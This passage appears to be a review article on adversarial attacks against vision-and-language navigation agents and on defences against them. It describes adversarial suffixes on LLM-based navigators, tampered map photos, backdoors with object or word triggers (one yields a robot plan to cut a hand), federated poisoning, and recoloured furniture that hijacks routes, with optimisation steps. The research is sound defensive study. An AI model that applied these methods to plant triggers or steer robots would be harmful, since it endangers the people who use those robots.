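# Adversarial attacks on vision-and-language navigation agents

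## How navigation agents work, and the first attacks on them (2018 to early 2024)

A vision-and-language navigation (VLN) agent is a program that steers a real or simulated robot through a building or along a street, using camera images to follow written directions. Developers hope to build household helpers, warehouse vehicles and rescue robots that take orders in ordinary sentences instead of map coordinates.

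An adversarial attack tries to make an agent go wrong by changing something it relies on. The change can be tiny, because neural networks sometimes react strongly to patterns that people barely notice. Researchers began attacking navigation agents around 2020, mostly with camera noise and altered wording. From 2024 they also tampered with stored map images, planted hidden triggers during training and altered objects in the rooms.

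### One episode of Room-to-Room

Anderson, Wu and colleagues (2017) defined the task in *Vision-and-Language Navigation* and built Room-to-Room (R2R), the benchmark that most later work uses. They picked routes through the 90 real buildings in Matterport3D, an existing collection of panoramic images, and paid crowd workers to write directions for a "smart robot". The resulting 21,567 instructions average 29 words. In one, the agent must go upstairs, pass a piano, go through an archway, turn right at the end of a hallway and wait by some moose antlers on the wall.

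The agent can move only between viewpoints, the fixed positions from which a camera took a panorama. Each building is represented as a graph whose nodes are these viewpoints, which are 2.25 metres apart on average. An edge joins two viewpoints if a robot could travel straight from one to the other. A typical building has 117 viewpoints with about four neighbours each.

The agent starts each episode at a viewpoint with an instruction to follow. At every step it receives the image for its current position and chooses either a neighbouring viewpoint or STOP. If it chooses a neighbour, the simulator moves it there instantly. Routes have four to six edges and average 10 metres, so a perfect run takes five to seven choices, including STOP.

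The earliest agent saw only the view ahead and had to turn its camera in 30-degree steps to look around. Later agents receive the whole panorama, divided into 36 views. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that this change alone raised success in unfamiliar buildings from 20% to 35%. A neural network turns the instruction and the views into lists of numbers, computes a score for each neighbouring location and for STOP, and takes the option with the highest score. An attack therefore only has to change which option scores highest.

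Newer benchmarks replace the graph with continuous environments, where the agent issues small commands such as "forward" or "turn left", and collisions and motor noise affect where it ends up. On a graph, the agent sees a room from only a handful of fixed positions, so an attacker has few images to account for, whereas in a continuous environment the agent's view changes with every small movement.

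### Scoring a route

An episode succeeds if the agent stops less than 3 metres from the goal, so an agent that passes through the goal but stops too far beyond it fails. Success rate (SR) is the share of episodes that succeed. Navigation error is the distance between the agent's stopping point and the goal. Anderson, Wu and colleagues measured it along the graph because a straight line might run through a wall. People following the R2R test instructions succeeded 86.4% of the time, compared with 20.4% for the first trained agent and 13.2% for an agent moving at random.

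The best agents have since caught up with people in simulation, scoring above 85% in unfamiliar buildings. Scores on physical robots are lower. Wang, Sheng and colleagues tested a method that scored 61% in simulation but 22% on a physical robot. A system with a separate planner and motion controller scored 51% on the robot.

SR ignores detours. To count them, Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, proposed success weighted by path length (SPL):

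SPL = (1/N) × Σ Sᵢ × ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

Here N is the number of episodes, Sᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest route and pᵢ is the distance the agent actually covered. If the shortest route is 10 metres and the agent walks 12.5 metres to reach the goal, its score for the episode is 10 / 12.5 = 0.8. If it stops in the wrong room, its score is 0, no matter how short the walk was.

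SPL combines failures and detours in a single number. An agent that succeeds half the time, always by the shortest route, has an SPL of 0.5, and so does an agent that always succeeds but walks twice as far as necessary. A study of attacks therefore needs to report SR as well as SPL to distinguish the two. *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) adds that SPL does not penalize turning in place and does not allow comparison between datasets whose routes differ much in length.

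### Why small errors matter

A route with five moves and a STOP requires six choices. If the agent gets each choice right 95% of the time, and the choices are independent, it completes the route with probability 0.95⁶, or about 74%. At 85% per choice, the probability falls to 0.85⁶, or about 38%. An attacker who lowers the accuracy of each choice by ten percentage points therefore roughly halves the success rate, even though the agent still gets most choices right.

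Real agents do not fit this arithmetic exactly, because the 3-metre rule allows a stop that is about one viewpoint off, and an agent can sometimes notice a wrong turn and come back. Agents are not very good at this, though. *MOON* (2026) examined situations just after a deviation and found that four recent navigation models continued without turning in 48% of them, while an expert that always follows the shortest path would do so in only 2%. Erasing the models' record of past images reduced the 48% to 11%, so that record seems to cause much of the problem. *Verify then Steer* (2026) describes a related fault, in which the agent misjudges how much of the instruction it has already completed.

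Developers are working on ways for agents to recover from mistakes. *CorrectNav* (2025) trains an agent over several rounds on corrections of its own mistakes. *AVERT-VLN* (2026) adds a second model that detects deviations and requests guidance from a person, which raised success on all three navigation systems tested. These methods address ordinary errors rather than attacks. An attacker who adds noise to every frame also corrupts the frames the agent would need to find its way back, and an attack that makes the agent choose STOP ends the episode before it can recover.

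### What the attacker can change, and what the attacker knows

Attacks can be compared by the access they require. To change the instruction, an attacker needs access to the channel between the user and the agent. NavTrust, a later benchmark, also includes malicious prompts of this kind. To change the camera frames, the attacker needs access to the robot's software, or perhaps to the lens to put a sticker on it. To alter the surroundings, the attacker only needs to enter the building and leave an object or a lamp there. Anyone who maintains or breaks into the system that holds a stored map can change the map. Someone who supplies training data or a finished model can plant a backdoor, a behaviour that stays dormant until a chosen trigger appears.

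The attacker's knowledge of the model matters as much. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how to change each input value to raise or lower a given score. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs, so the search is slower and less precise. In a transfer attack, which falls between the two, the attacker computes a harmful input on a freely available model and hopes that it also works on the target.

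The survey *Safety of Embodied Navigation* (Wang, Hu and Mu, 2025) divides attacks differently, into physical attacks and attacks on the model, though its table also marks each attack as white-box or black-box. The label "physical" can mislead because it covers, for instance, a noise attack that only changed pixel values in simulated images and put nothing in front of a camera.

Attackers also have different aims. Disruption means making the agent fail its instruction in any way, while steering means making it do something the attacker chose, such as travelling to a particular room. Forced stopping is a simple form of steering in which the attacker chooses the action but not the place. These aims differ greatly in difficulty. At a viewpoint with four neighbours, the agent has five options, including stopping, and any of the four wrong ones may be enough to disrupt it. To steer the agent to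 a chosen room, the attacker must make it take one particular option at each viewpoint along the way. To force a stop, the attacker needs to succeed only once, anywhere short of the goal.

For this reason, attack success rates (ASR) from different papers should not be compared directly. An agent with an SR of 60% fails 40% of its episodes with no attacker present. A study that counts every failure as a success for the attack would therefore start with an ASR of 40%, while a study that counts only arrivals at a room of the attacker's choosing would start near zero. A reported ASR of 70% would be modest in the first study but alarming in the second. Wang, Hu and Mu similarly complain that studies across the field are hard to compare directly because they use different metrics and different, often purpose-built, datasets.

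### One noise pattern for every frame

The survey cites a 2020 study by Aishan Liu and colleagues as an early attack on embodied agents. The study altered the textures and shapes of objects to mislead an agent that answers questions about a house. *Consistent Attack* (Ying, Qiaoben and colleagues, 2022) targeted navigation agents that did not use language. These agents did the PointGoal task, in which the goal is a set of coordinates, in the Habitat simulator.

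They looked for a single pattern of noise, δ, to add to every frame the agent sees. Such universal noise already existed for image classifiers. The obvious way to adapt it is to record frames from normal runs and find the pattern that most reduces the probability of the agent's preferred action across those frames. This method has two problems. The noise changes the agent's path, so after a few steps the agent sees images that were never in the recording, and some mistakes matter far more than others.

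Ying and colleagues therefore minimised the agent's total expected reward under the noise. They proved that the gradient of that reward is proportional to

E[ Q(s, a) × ∇ log π(a | s + δ) ]

where π(a | s + δ) is the probability that the agent takes action a when it sees state s with the noise added, and Q(s, a) is the reward that follows from that action while the noise stays on. The average runs over the states the disturbed agent actually visits. In practice the attacker runs the agent with the current noise, adjusts the noise, and runs it again. One version of the attack uses the full reward. Another, Trajectory UAP, needs to know only whether the agent arrived.

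Five recorded runs were enough to compute the noise. In buildings from Matterport3D, the collection that underlies R2R, Trajectory UAP cut the success rate of an agent with a depth sensor from 0.80 to 0.01, but the plain borrowed noise alone cut it to 0.04. With a colour camera in the same buildings, the plain noise was slightly more effective than the new methods, leaving a success rate of 0.00 against 0.01 and 0.02. Trajectory UAP had a clear advantage in Gibson, another set of buildings, where the depth agent's success rate fell from 0.92 to 0.44 with plain noise and to 0.05 with Trajectory UAP.

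Ying and colleagues report no test with random noise of the same strength, so it is unclear how much of the damage comes from the attack's careful design and how much from degraded image quality. The attack is also white-box. They suggest that a patch stuck on the sensor could produce a constant disturbance in the real world, which is plausible but untested in their work.

### Swapping words in the instruction

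A year earlier, *Adversarial Reinforced Instruction Attacker for Robust Vision-Language Navigation* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) had attacked the other input, the text. Its attacker, DR-Attacker, is a small network that works alongside the navigator. At each step it receives the current view and the instruction and replaces exactly one word. It can replace only words for objects and places, and the replacement must come from the same instruction, so "table" might become "stairs". It chooses the swap by combining estimates of how important each word is at that step and how much damage each replacement would do.

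Such an attacker has no list of correct answers to learn from, so Lin and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning (trial and reward). The attacker's reward is the navigator's with the sign reversed. It gains a point when the navigator moves away from the goal, loses one when the navigator gets closer, and gains or loses three points depending on where the navigator stops.

This is an odd threat, because anyone who can rewrite the instruction at every step could simply write a new one. But Lin and colleagues built the attacker mainly to help train the navigator. They train the two in turns, each against the other's latest version, and also train the navigator to identify the word that the attacker replaced. They then train the navigator again on the original instructions.

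| Stage | SR in unseen R2R buildings |
|---|---|
| Navigator before adversarial training | 48.0% |
| Same navigator under attack | 46.6% |
| After adversarial training | 49.6% |
| After further training on original instructions | 53.2% |

The attack itself lowered the navigator's score by only 1.4 points. It did much more harm in a related task where the agent follows a dialogue, cutting average progress towards the goal from 3.88 to 1.95 metres. But replacing words at random cut progress to 2.15 metres, so the learned choice of words added little.

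The rise from 48.0% to 53.2% may also overstate the benefit of training against the attacker. The last stage ran for 200,000 iterations, compared with 40,000 for the original navigator, and Lin and colleagues did not give the original navigator the same extra training without an attacker. EnvDrop, the earlier system whose architecture they reused, had a published score of 52%. Training against the attacker probably helped somewhat, but it is less clear whether it made the navigator harder to attack, because the stage-by-stage results do not include a test of the finished navigator against an attacker newly trained to beat it.

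### A suffix that misleads language models

By 2024 some navigators were built around a large language model, and attacks developed for chatbots also worked on them. Wen, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *How Secure Are Large Language Models (LLMs) for Navigation in Urban Environments?*, attacked VELMA, which navigates street-view images of New York. VELMA extracts landmarks from the directions, uses an image-recognition model to check which of them are in view, and describes the result in text. From this text, a language model chooses whether to go forward, turn left, turn right, turn around or stop.

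The attack appends a string of tokens to that text and leaves the camera images unchanged. The attacker starts with an arbitrary string and revises it repeatedly. In each round, the attacker uses gradients to list promising replacements for each token, tries a random selection of them, and keeps the one that most reduces the probability of the correct action.

Without an attack, the strongest VELMA model completed 24.5% of its tasks on Touchdown, a set of street routes in New York. A suffix computed on the language model family it was built from cut that to 3.9%, and a suffix from a different model, Vicuna, cut it to 11.2%. The attack also transferred to a version of VELMA that used GPT-4, whose weights the attackers did not have, and cut task completion from 10.0% to 3.8%. Wen and colleagues call this black-box, although it is a transfer attack in the sense above. Another navigator, LM-Nav,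 dropped from eight successes in ten to one in a small environment and three in a larger one.

These are large relative falls, though VELMA's performance was low even without an attack. The attacks disrupted the agent's navigation but didn't steer it to a chosen place. Wen and colleagues also didn't report the effect of a suffix of random tokens, which would have been a useful comparison because irrelevant text can confuse a language model without any optimisation.

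As a defence, they reworded the prompt to direct the model's attention back to the words that matter for navigation. The best variant, which gives the model a role to play, raised the strongest VELMA model from 3.9% to 12.8% on Touchdown, about half its score without an attack. They tested the defence with suffixes computed beforehand. An adaptive attacker, who knows about the rewording and optimises the suffix against it, might well do better.

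## Tampered map images and backdoored models (2024)

The attacks described so far change what an agent reads or sees during an episode. An attacker can also act before the episode, by editing the map the robot plans with or by training the model it runs. Research teams demonstrated both in 2024. Unlike the attacks described above, some of these steer the agent towards a place the attacker chooses.

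### Editing the photos in a stored map

In *Malicious Path Manipulations via Exploitation of Representation Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language Navigation Systems* (2024), Islam, Salman and colleagues attacked LM-Nav, the outdoor navigator that Wen and colleagues had confused using a suffix. LM-Nav plans its whole route in advance on a stored map, a graph built from earlier drives. Each node holds a GPS position, a forward-facing photo and a rear-facing photo. Shah and colleagues built the system from three existing models without further training and ran it on a real robot (*LM-Nav*, 2022).

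GPT-3, a language model, turns the instruction into an ordered list of landmarks, such as "a fire hydrant" and "a stop sign". CLIP then converts each landmark phrase and each photo into a list of numbers called an embedding. It was trained to give photos embeddings close to those of the phrases that describe them. LM-Nav uses the similarity of two embeddings to compute the probability that a node shows a given landmark. The planner looks for the path with the highest sum of landmark probabilities minus a penalty for distance. A separate driving model, ViNG, drives the robot from node to node.

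Whoever controls the photos therefore has a great deal of control over the route. To make a photo x₀ pass for something else, the attacker looks for a small change Δx that minimises

L = ½ ‖ f(x₀ + Δx) − f(x_target) ‖²

where f is CLIP's embedding and x_target is the phrase or image that the photo should match. The attacker follows the gradient of this loss for up to 12,000 steps. This makes the attack white-box, but anyone can download CLIP. By the reported signal-to-noise ratios of 40 to 43 decibels, the altered photos differ from the originals by only about two brightness levels out of 255.

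To send the robot to a chosen node, the attacker

1. finds the shortest path from the start to that node,
2. assigns the landmarks, in order, to the nodes on this path whose photos already resemble them most, with the attacker's node as the last landmark,
3. alters the photos at those nodes to match their landmark phrases,
4. looks for other nodes in the map that still match a landmark better, and alters their photos to resemble the image that matches it worst.

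Islam and colleagues tested this on a workstation, using two recorded maps with 278 and 241 nodes and ten routes each. In all 20 cases, LM-Nav's route ended somewhere other than the intended goal. It ended at the attacker's node in 12 cases, nine on the larger map and three on the smaller one.

They attribute this to the planner adding up scores. Suppose an altered node scores 0.9 for the first landmark and, by accident, 0.6 for the last one. The attacker's node scores 0.8 for the last landmark, but reaching it subtracts 0.3. Continuing to the attacker's node gives 0.9 + 0.8 − 0.3 = 1.4, while stopping at the altered node gives 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5, so the planner ends the route too early. This offers little protection, because an attacker with a copy of LM-Nav could run the planner on the altered map, notice the problem and lower the earlier node's score.

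A bigger obstacle is that the attacker has to know or guess the instruction, because the procedure starts from its landmark phrases. The attacker also needs write access to the map, which would also allow cruder attacks, such as swapping photos between nodes. Unlike those, the subtle version would leave nothing visibly wrong to a person looking through the map. A cryptographic checksum of each photo would reveal both kinds of tampering, provided the operator computed it before the attacker gained access.

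### Detecting the altered photos with noise

Islam and colleagues also propose a way to detect the changes from the photos alone. They add a tiny amount of Gaussian noise to a photo and measure how far its embedding moves. Embeddings of altered photos move much further than those of ordinary ones.

To test this, they altered every photo in the 278-node map and compared the results with the originals. With noise of standard deviation 10⁻⁵ and a threshold of 0.203 on the movement, the detector had an accuracy of 0.963 and an F1 score of 0.961 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms). On a balanced sample, these scores imply that the detector missed about 7% of the altered nodes and raised almost no false alarms. That would work very well in practice, because the attack has to alter several nodes per route and the operator needs to catch only one.

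Islam and colleagues mention no separate set of images for choosing the threshold and the noise level. They probably chose both on the same images they used to measure accuracy, which tends to inflate the measured accuracy, and they warn that the useful range of noise may differ on other data. They also report no test with an adaptive attacker, who could minimise the loss averaged over many noisy copies of the photo. This should produce alterations that are less sensitive to noise.

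It is also unclear whether the attack and the detector still work after the image is saved as an ordinary 8-bit file, which stores each colour value as one of 256 levels. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, neighbouring levels are about 0.004 apart. Rounding to the nearest level causes an error of about 0.001, roughly a hundred times the standard deviation of the detector's noise. Altered embeddings are so sensitive that saving the photo might partly undo the attack, but the alterations average about two levels, so rounding would not simply erase them. Islam and colleagues report no test of this, though it would be easy to run and matters a great deal for a map stored on disk.

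### A yoga ball that makes the agent stop

*Everyday Object Meets Vision-and-Language Navigation Agent via Backdoor* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a backdoor attack in which the attacker controls the training data and the training process, then uploads the finished model to a public platform for others to download. The model navigates normally until it sees a particular object, and then chooses STOP. The object needs no special pattern, unlike the altered objects that researchers have used to stop agents without a backdoor.

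He and colleagues chose a yoga ball, a wall painting and a door from buildings outside the training set. The attacker needs a photo of the object in advance, or a chance to put the object in the building. During training, they pasted the photo at random positions into views of other buildings, poisoning 20% of each batch. They call the method the IPR Backdoor, after its three phases of imitation learning, pretraining and reinforcement learning. It has four ingredients:

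- The See2Stop loss is used in imitation learning, where the agent learns to copy correct actions. It makes STOP the correct action whenever the trigger is in view.
- The anchor loss applies to the image encoder during pretraining. It pulls the embedding of any view containing the trigger towards the embedding of the word "Stop".
- The consistency loss keeps the embeddings of clean views close to those of the original encoder.
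- The backdoor-aware reward gives the agent points in reinforcement learning for stopping at the trigger and takes points away for moving on. It leaves the normal reward in place everywhere else.

He and colleagues added these one at a time to HAMT, a 2021 navigation model that keeps a memory of past views. The trigger response below is their attack success rate, the share of encounters with the yoga ball in which the agent stops.

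| Training | Normal SR | Trigger response |
|---|---|---|
| See2Stop loss | 57.34% | 75% |
| With anchor loss | 40.05% | 2% |
| With anchor and consistency losses | 56.04% | 100% |
| The same, plus reinforcement learning with the normal reward | 66.52% | 73% |
| The same, but with the backdoor-aware reward | 66.18% | 100% |

The drop to 2% is surprising, since the anchor loss is meant to strengthen the backdoor. Without a constraint to keep the encodings of clean views from shifting, the encoder maps nearly every image near "Stop". The agent then cannot distinguish a view with a yoga ball from one without, and its normal navigation suffers too. Adding the consistency loss fixes both problems. Reinforcement learning with the normal reward then weakens the backdoor again, because that reward does not encourage stopping for a ball.

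An unmodified HAMT with the same kind of training has an SR of 65.90%, so a user who checks the downloaded model on the standard benchmark would notice nothing. The model backdoored with the door trigger has a similar SR of 65.93%. He and colleagues measured these rates in the test buildings that do not contain the trigger. Those buildings presumably have plenty of doors, so the backdoor seems to respond to the one door in the photo and not to doors in general.

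The perfect trigger response rests on little data. The yoga ball, painting and door were tested with 52, 117 and 104 instructions, but people wrote only 12, 27 and 24 of these, and the rest were ChatGPT paraphrases. R2R has three written instructions per route, so the written ones probably cover just four, nine and eight routes. Even if the 12 written instructions for the yoga ball counted as independent trials, 12 successes would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 22%. Stronger evidence comes from a test in which He and colleagues pasted the ball into views along 99 routes, each with an instruction written by a person, and the agent stopped in 97% of cases. However, the model was also trained on images with a pasted ball.

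In the tests with real objects, the simulator moved the agent along the correct route so that it was sure to see the trigger. The 100% figure therefore applies only after the agent sees the object. In normal use, HAMT fails about a third of its episodes, and in some of those it would never reach the object.

He and colleagues also changed the hue, brightness, contrast and saturation of the images, and the trigger response stayed at 100%. Rewording the instruction to stress walking past the object made no difference either. Simple image preprocessing therefore does not work as a defence. This is unsurprising, because the object remains recognisable, and a model that could no longer recognise a yoga ball would also have trouble with the landmarks it needs. Reducing the poisoned share to 5% of the training data still gave a response of 94% after reinforcement learning. The fall to 73% under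 the normal reward suggests that users might weaken a backdoor by training a downloaded model further on clean data, but 73% is still far too high, and the experiment was not designed to test this defence.

### One poisoned house among many

An attacker does not always need control of the whole training process. In federated learning, each household trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the updated weights to a server, which averages them. This keeps images of people's homes private, but it also prevents the server from checking what a household trained on.

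*Navigation as Attackers Wish?* (Zhang, Di and colleagues, 2022), published at a language-processing conference in June 2024, describes a backdoor that steers the agent. The trigger is a fixed pattern of random noise added to one of the agent's views. In the attacker's households, the training data marks the view with the pattern as the correct direction, regardless of the instruction. An attacker who can later add the pattern to the agent's views could mark out a route step by step.

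Five of the 61 training houses were malicious, and the server drew 12 houses per round, so on average one of the 12 updates was poisoned. The agent then chose the marked view in unfamiliar R2R buildings 68% of the time with EnvDrop and 85% with another navigation model, CLIP-ViL, compared with 5% for both without the attack. Normal SR stayed at 46.5% for EnvDrop and fell from 53.4% to 52.2% for CLIP-ViL.

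These attack success rates apply only to single steps at which the pattern is present. If the steps were independent, an attacker would succeed in steering an agent through five marked viewpoints in a row about 44% of the time for CLIP-ViL (0.85⁵) and about 15% for EnvDrop (0.68⁵). Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that the attack may not be practical with a real object, because the trigger would have to look right from many angles.

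Defending the server is difficult because houses differ so much that an honest update from an unusual house can look as suspicious as a poisoned one. Zhang and colleagues propose a defence called Prompt-Based Aggregation, which compares two short vectors, called prompts, from each household rather than the full updates. Each household trains these prompts with its model, which adds them to its image and text features just before it works out which words of the instruction matter for the current view. A poisoned model learns to ignore the words, so its prompts should change in a different direction from everyone else's. The server keeps the updates whose prompts changed in similar directions and discards the outliers.

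| Attack success in unfamiliar R2R buildings | EnvDrop | CLIP-ViL |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 68% | 85% |
| FLTrust, an existing defence | 88% | 97% |
| Prompt-Based Aggregation | 64% | 76% |
| Prompt-Based Aggregation, adaptive attacker | 68% | 80% |

The existing defence made things worse. Methods of this kind can mistakenly discard legitimate updates, which gives the poisoned ones more weight. Prompt-Based Aggregation helped, and it helped more on RxR, a larger, multilingual benchmark, where it cut attack success from 66% to 41% for EnvDrop and from 73% to 49% for CLIP-ViL.

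Zhang and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker, whose households send back the server's original prompts unchanged. For EnvDrop on R2R, this attacker brought attack success back to 68%, the same as with no defence, although they conclude that it does not get past the defence. The attacker is also fairly naive, since a malicious household could train a second, clean copy of the model and send the prompts from that one. With ten or more malicious households, attack success approached 100% against every defence they tried.

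### Triggers that start a longer plan

He and colleagues say their main limitation is that the backdoor can only make the agent stop. In *BEAT*, Zhan, Ha and colleagues (2025) made household agents carry out a series of actions. These agents run on vision-language models, which take images and text and produce text. When one agent sees a knife, it abandons its task, picks up the knife and puts it on the sofa. Another picks up a vase and drops it on the floor. The successful examples took nine steps on average.

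They first fine-tuned each model on a mixture of normal and malicious runs. This alone produced an imprecise backdoor. On one benchmark, InternVL3-8B started the malicious plan in 81% of episodes without the trigger. In a second stage, they showed the model pairs of situations with the same history, one with the trigger object in view and one without, and trained it to prefer the malicious action only in the first. False activations fell to zero. Much like the consistency loss in the IPR Backdoor, the second stage teaches the model when not to react, which is the hard part of both attacks.

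With both stages, the agents completed the attacker's plan in 59% to 81% of the scenarios containing the object. When the researchers put the knife in odd places such as a bathroom or a garden, the agents started the malicious plan 92.3% of the time, but did not necessarily finish it. The same agents completed only 18% to 34% of their normal tasks. This is slightly better than agents trained on clean data alone, so the backdoor is well hidden, but it is still too low for home use. The attacker's plan is also easier to learn than the normal tasks because it is always the same. The experiments used simulated household chores with a fixed menu of high-level actions, so it remains to be shown that a trigger can send an R2R agent along a whole new route.

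### Trigger words and a checker for plans

Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025), in *MuTRAP*, put the trigger in the text instead. They target a language model that turns a request such as "make coffee" into a list of robot actions. The backdoor is in a soft prompt, a small set of learned numbers that a robot's supplier adds to each request to adapt the model to a setting such as a kitchen or hospital. An attacker can plant the backdoor by training the soft prompt or supplying its training data, without changing the large model, which runs on a central server.

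The attack uses several trigger words at once, so that it still works if someone discovers one of them. With ten hand-picked triggers, words that were not triggers set off the malicious plan up to 71.6% of the time. Al Nahian and colleagues instead used gradients to learn which word fragments work best as triggers, which cut this rate to 2.5%. With two triggers, attack success ranged from 97.3% to 100% across seven language models. The success measure gives partial credit for each malicious step in the plan, including harmless-looking ones such as finding a knife.

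They also ran a plan on a real robot arm, using a toy hand. Given the request "serve apple herical", where "herical" is the trigger, the system produced a plan that ended with cutting the hand. The demonstration shows that a robot can carry out such a plan, but the attacker still has to get the trigger into the request. Someone who can do that could often ask for something harmful directly, so the backdoor matters most where a filter screens requests or where a person would overlook a single odd word.

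*MuTRAP* leaves defences to future work. Several of the same researchers then built one, *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), and tested it on a new dataset of household plans. In PROTEA, a second language model judges the plan before the robot carries it out. To make this easier, PROTEA removes irrelevant objects from the description of the room and updates the state of the room after each action in the plan. This should help when the harmful steps are far apart, for example when a robot pours detergent into a glass and, many steps later, pours the glass into a coffee maker.

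Checking plans step by step helped models that were poor at spotting harmful plans in a single reading. Phi-4, for example, caught only 51% of them when it read the whole plan at once, and did substantially better step by step. For three models that were already good at this, checking each step mostly added false alarms. Grok-3-mini caught about 95% of harmful plans either way, but the share of its warnings that were correct fell from 93% to 69%. It objected to harmless actions such as walking towards a bin. In a real home, where almost every plan is harmless, an even larger share of the warnings would be false.

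Altaweel and colleagues made their harmful plans by inserting dangerous steps into ordinary plans, so the results don't directly show how well PROTEA would work against MuTRAP. A plan that ends with cutting a hand should be easy to catch. The yoga ball attack is harder to catch, because HAMT doesn't produce a written plan for a judge to read, and stopping next to a ball doesn't look harmful.

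## Objects altered to stop or divert the agent (2024 to 2025)

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Hijacking Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents with Adversarial Environmental Attacks*, attacked a model that nobody had tampered with, whereas the yoga-ball attack works only on a model that the attacker trained. In simulation, they recoloured a piece of furniture so that an agent arriving next to it would stop or head for a place the attacker had chosen.

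The attacker has no access to the robot and doesn't know what instruction it will receive. But the attack is white-box, so the attacker needs the model's weights. The attacker also needs a 3D model of the building and some example instructions whose routes pass the furniture.

### From the agent's choice back to the colours of a sofa

A 3D model of a room consists of a mesh, which is a surface made of small triangles, and a texture, which is a flat image that covers the mesh like wallpaper. Rendering turns these into the picture a camera would take. For each pixel, the renderer finds the visible triangle and computes the pixel's colour from the texture and the lighting.

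A differentiable renderer also computes how each pixel would change if the scene changed slightly. The survey *Differentiable Rendering* (2020) explains that this is easy for colours, which are computed with ordinary arithmetic, but hard for shapes, because the choice of which triangle a pixel shows is all-or-nothing and has no useful gradient. Yang and colleagues avoided this difficulty by changing only colours. They used PyTorch3D, an open-source library that Facebook AI Research introduced in *Accelerating 3D Deep Learning with PyTorch3D* (2020). *MeshAdv* (2018) had already used a differentiable renderer to make 3D objects that fool image-recognition models.

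Suppose a pixel shows one point on a sofa, and the lighting dims that point by 20%. Raising the point's red value by 0.10 raises the pixel's red value by 0.08. The navigation model's gradients show how a redder pixel changes the score of each option. Multiplying the two effects shows how the colour of the sofa changes the agent's choice.

To compute the colours, the attacker

1. picks a viewpoint, a large object visible from it, and a route from there to the attacker's destination,
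2. renders what the agent would see at that viewpoint,
3. gives HAMT this view together with an instruction and the views from the agent's journey so far,
4. compares HAMT's probabilities for the next step with the step the attacker wants,
5. traces the error back through HAMT and the renderer to the texture, and discards the part that concerns anything other than the object,
6. adjusts the object's colours slightly and repeats.

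The error for a whole route is

L = − Σ ln π(aₜ | instruction, route so far, views so far)

where aₜ is the option the attacker wants at step t and π is the probability HAMT gives it. A step with probability 0.9 adds only 0.1 to the error, while one with probability 0.05 adds 3.0, so the optimisation concentrates on the steps the agent is least likely to take. For a forced stop, the sum has a single term, for STOP.

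Colours computed for one episode might work only with that instruction and that route to the sofa, since HAMT's choice depends on both. Yang and colleagues therefore averaged the error over R2R training episodes that pass through the same viewpoint, then tested each object with a new instruction and a new route. Their supplementary material lists 1,735 training episodes for 273 test cases, or about six per case, so the attacker needs few examples. Each attack took about 40 minutes to compute on one graphics processor.

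### Stopping, steering and disruption

Yang and colleagues computed separate textures for stopping the agent and for steering it. They also ran both attacks on RxR, which uses the same buildings as R2R. *Room-Across-Room* (2020) introduced RxR, with 126,000 instructions for 16,500 paths. Its instructions average 78 words, compared with 29 in R2R.

| Outcome | R2R, normal | R2R, attacked | RxR, normal | RxR, attacked |
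|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Stopping textures* | | | | |
| Stops at the object | 0.98% | 75.98% | 14.17% | 25.20% |
| *Steering textures* | | | | |
| Ends at the attacker's destination | 3.66% | 21.61% | 5.51% | 20.47% |
| Reaches that destination at any point | 11.36% | 38.46% | 35.43% | 78.74% |
| Completes the user's instruction | 82.42% | 53.85% | 59.06% | 25.59% |

The steering figures for R2R cover all 273 cases. The stopping test excluded episodes that end at the object anyway, and its percentages are consistent with 155 stops in 204 cases.

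On R2R, the steering textures disrupted the agent more often than they steered it to the attacker's destination. The agent failed the user's instruction in 126 of the 273 cases, up from 48 without the attack, but ended at the attacker's destination in only 59. In at least 67 cases, it ended up somewhere that neither the user nor the attacker wanted. Attacks that forced the agent to stop succeeded far more often, as expected, because they need to change only one of its choices.

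Steering is easier for an attacker who can react to the robot's movements. In *Test-time Adversarial Takeover* (2026), an operator steers a real wheeled robot in a corridor by switching between noise patches for different directions. The patches cover the middle quarter of the image that the robot's control model receives. Unlike an attacker who recolours a sofa, the operator can correct a wrong turn, but must also be able to alter the image.

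The stopping attack was much weaker on RxR, which Yang and colleagues attribute to route length. RxR routes average about 10.5 steps, compared with 6.1 in R2R, so a model trained on RxR learns not to stop early, and the attack tried to make it stop between the fourth and sixth steps. The steering results fit this explanation, since the agent reached the attacker's destination in 79% of cases but stopped there in only 20%. However, the agent also passed through that destination in 35% of cases without the attack, and its paths under attack did not match the attacker's route closely, so it probably reached the destination in some cases by wandering. Placing the altered objects late on RxR routes would test the explanation more directly.

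A tendency not to stop early may protect the agent from forced stops, but attacks can still disrupt its navigation. The steering textures cut success on the user's instruction by more than half on RxR, compared with about a third on R2R.

### What makes the attack stronger

Yang and colleagues varied the settings on about half of the R2R cases. With the standard settings, the agent ended at the attacker's destination in 19.05% of these cases.

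| Change to the standard settings | Ends at the attacker's destination |
|---|---|
| Render only the object's viewpoint, not the next two as well | 4.08% |
| Use one instruction per training route instead of three | 12.93% |
| Limit colour changes to 0.1 instead of 0.3 | 16.33% |
| Allow colour changes of up to 0.5 | 22.45% |
| Train for 600 rounds instead of 300 | 26.53% |

Rendering more views of the object matters most, because the agent still sees the object as it moves on, from angles that a single view doesn't cover. Longer training also helped a lot, although 900 rounds were no better than 600. The main figure of 21.61% comes from 300 rounds, so it probably understates what this attacker could achieve.

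Colour values run from 0 to 1, so the standard limit of 0.3 allows changes of about 77 brightness levels out of 255. Changes that large are easy to see, unlike the changes of about two levels in LM-Nav's map photos. But cutting the limit to a third weakened the attack by less than three percentage points, so a subtler version may be feasible.

Larger objects make the attack more effective. Yang and colleagues scored how closely the agent followed the attacker's route on a scale from 0 to 100, and the score rose by 0.59 points for each additional percent of the view that the object filled at the first viewpoint. Sofas and tables were especially effective, probably because of their size. Whether the instruction mentioned the object made no statistically significant difference (p = 0.467), so a user is unlikely to prevent the attack by leaving the object out. The researchers link this result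 to earlier evidence that navigation agents connect words to objects only weakly.

### How far the results carry over
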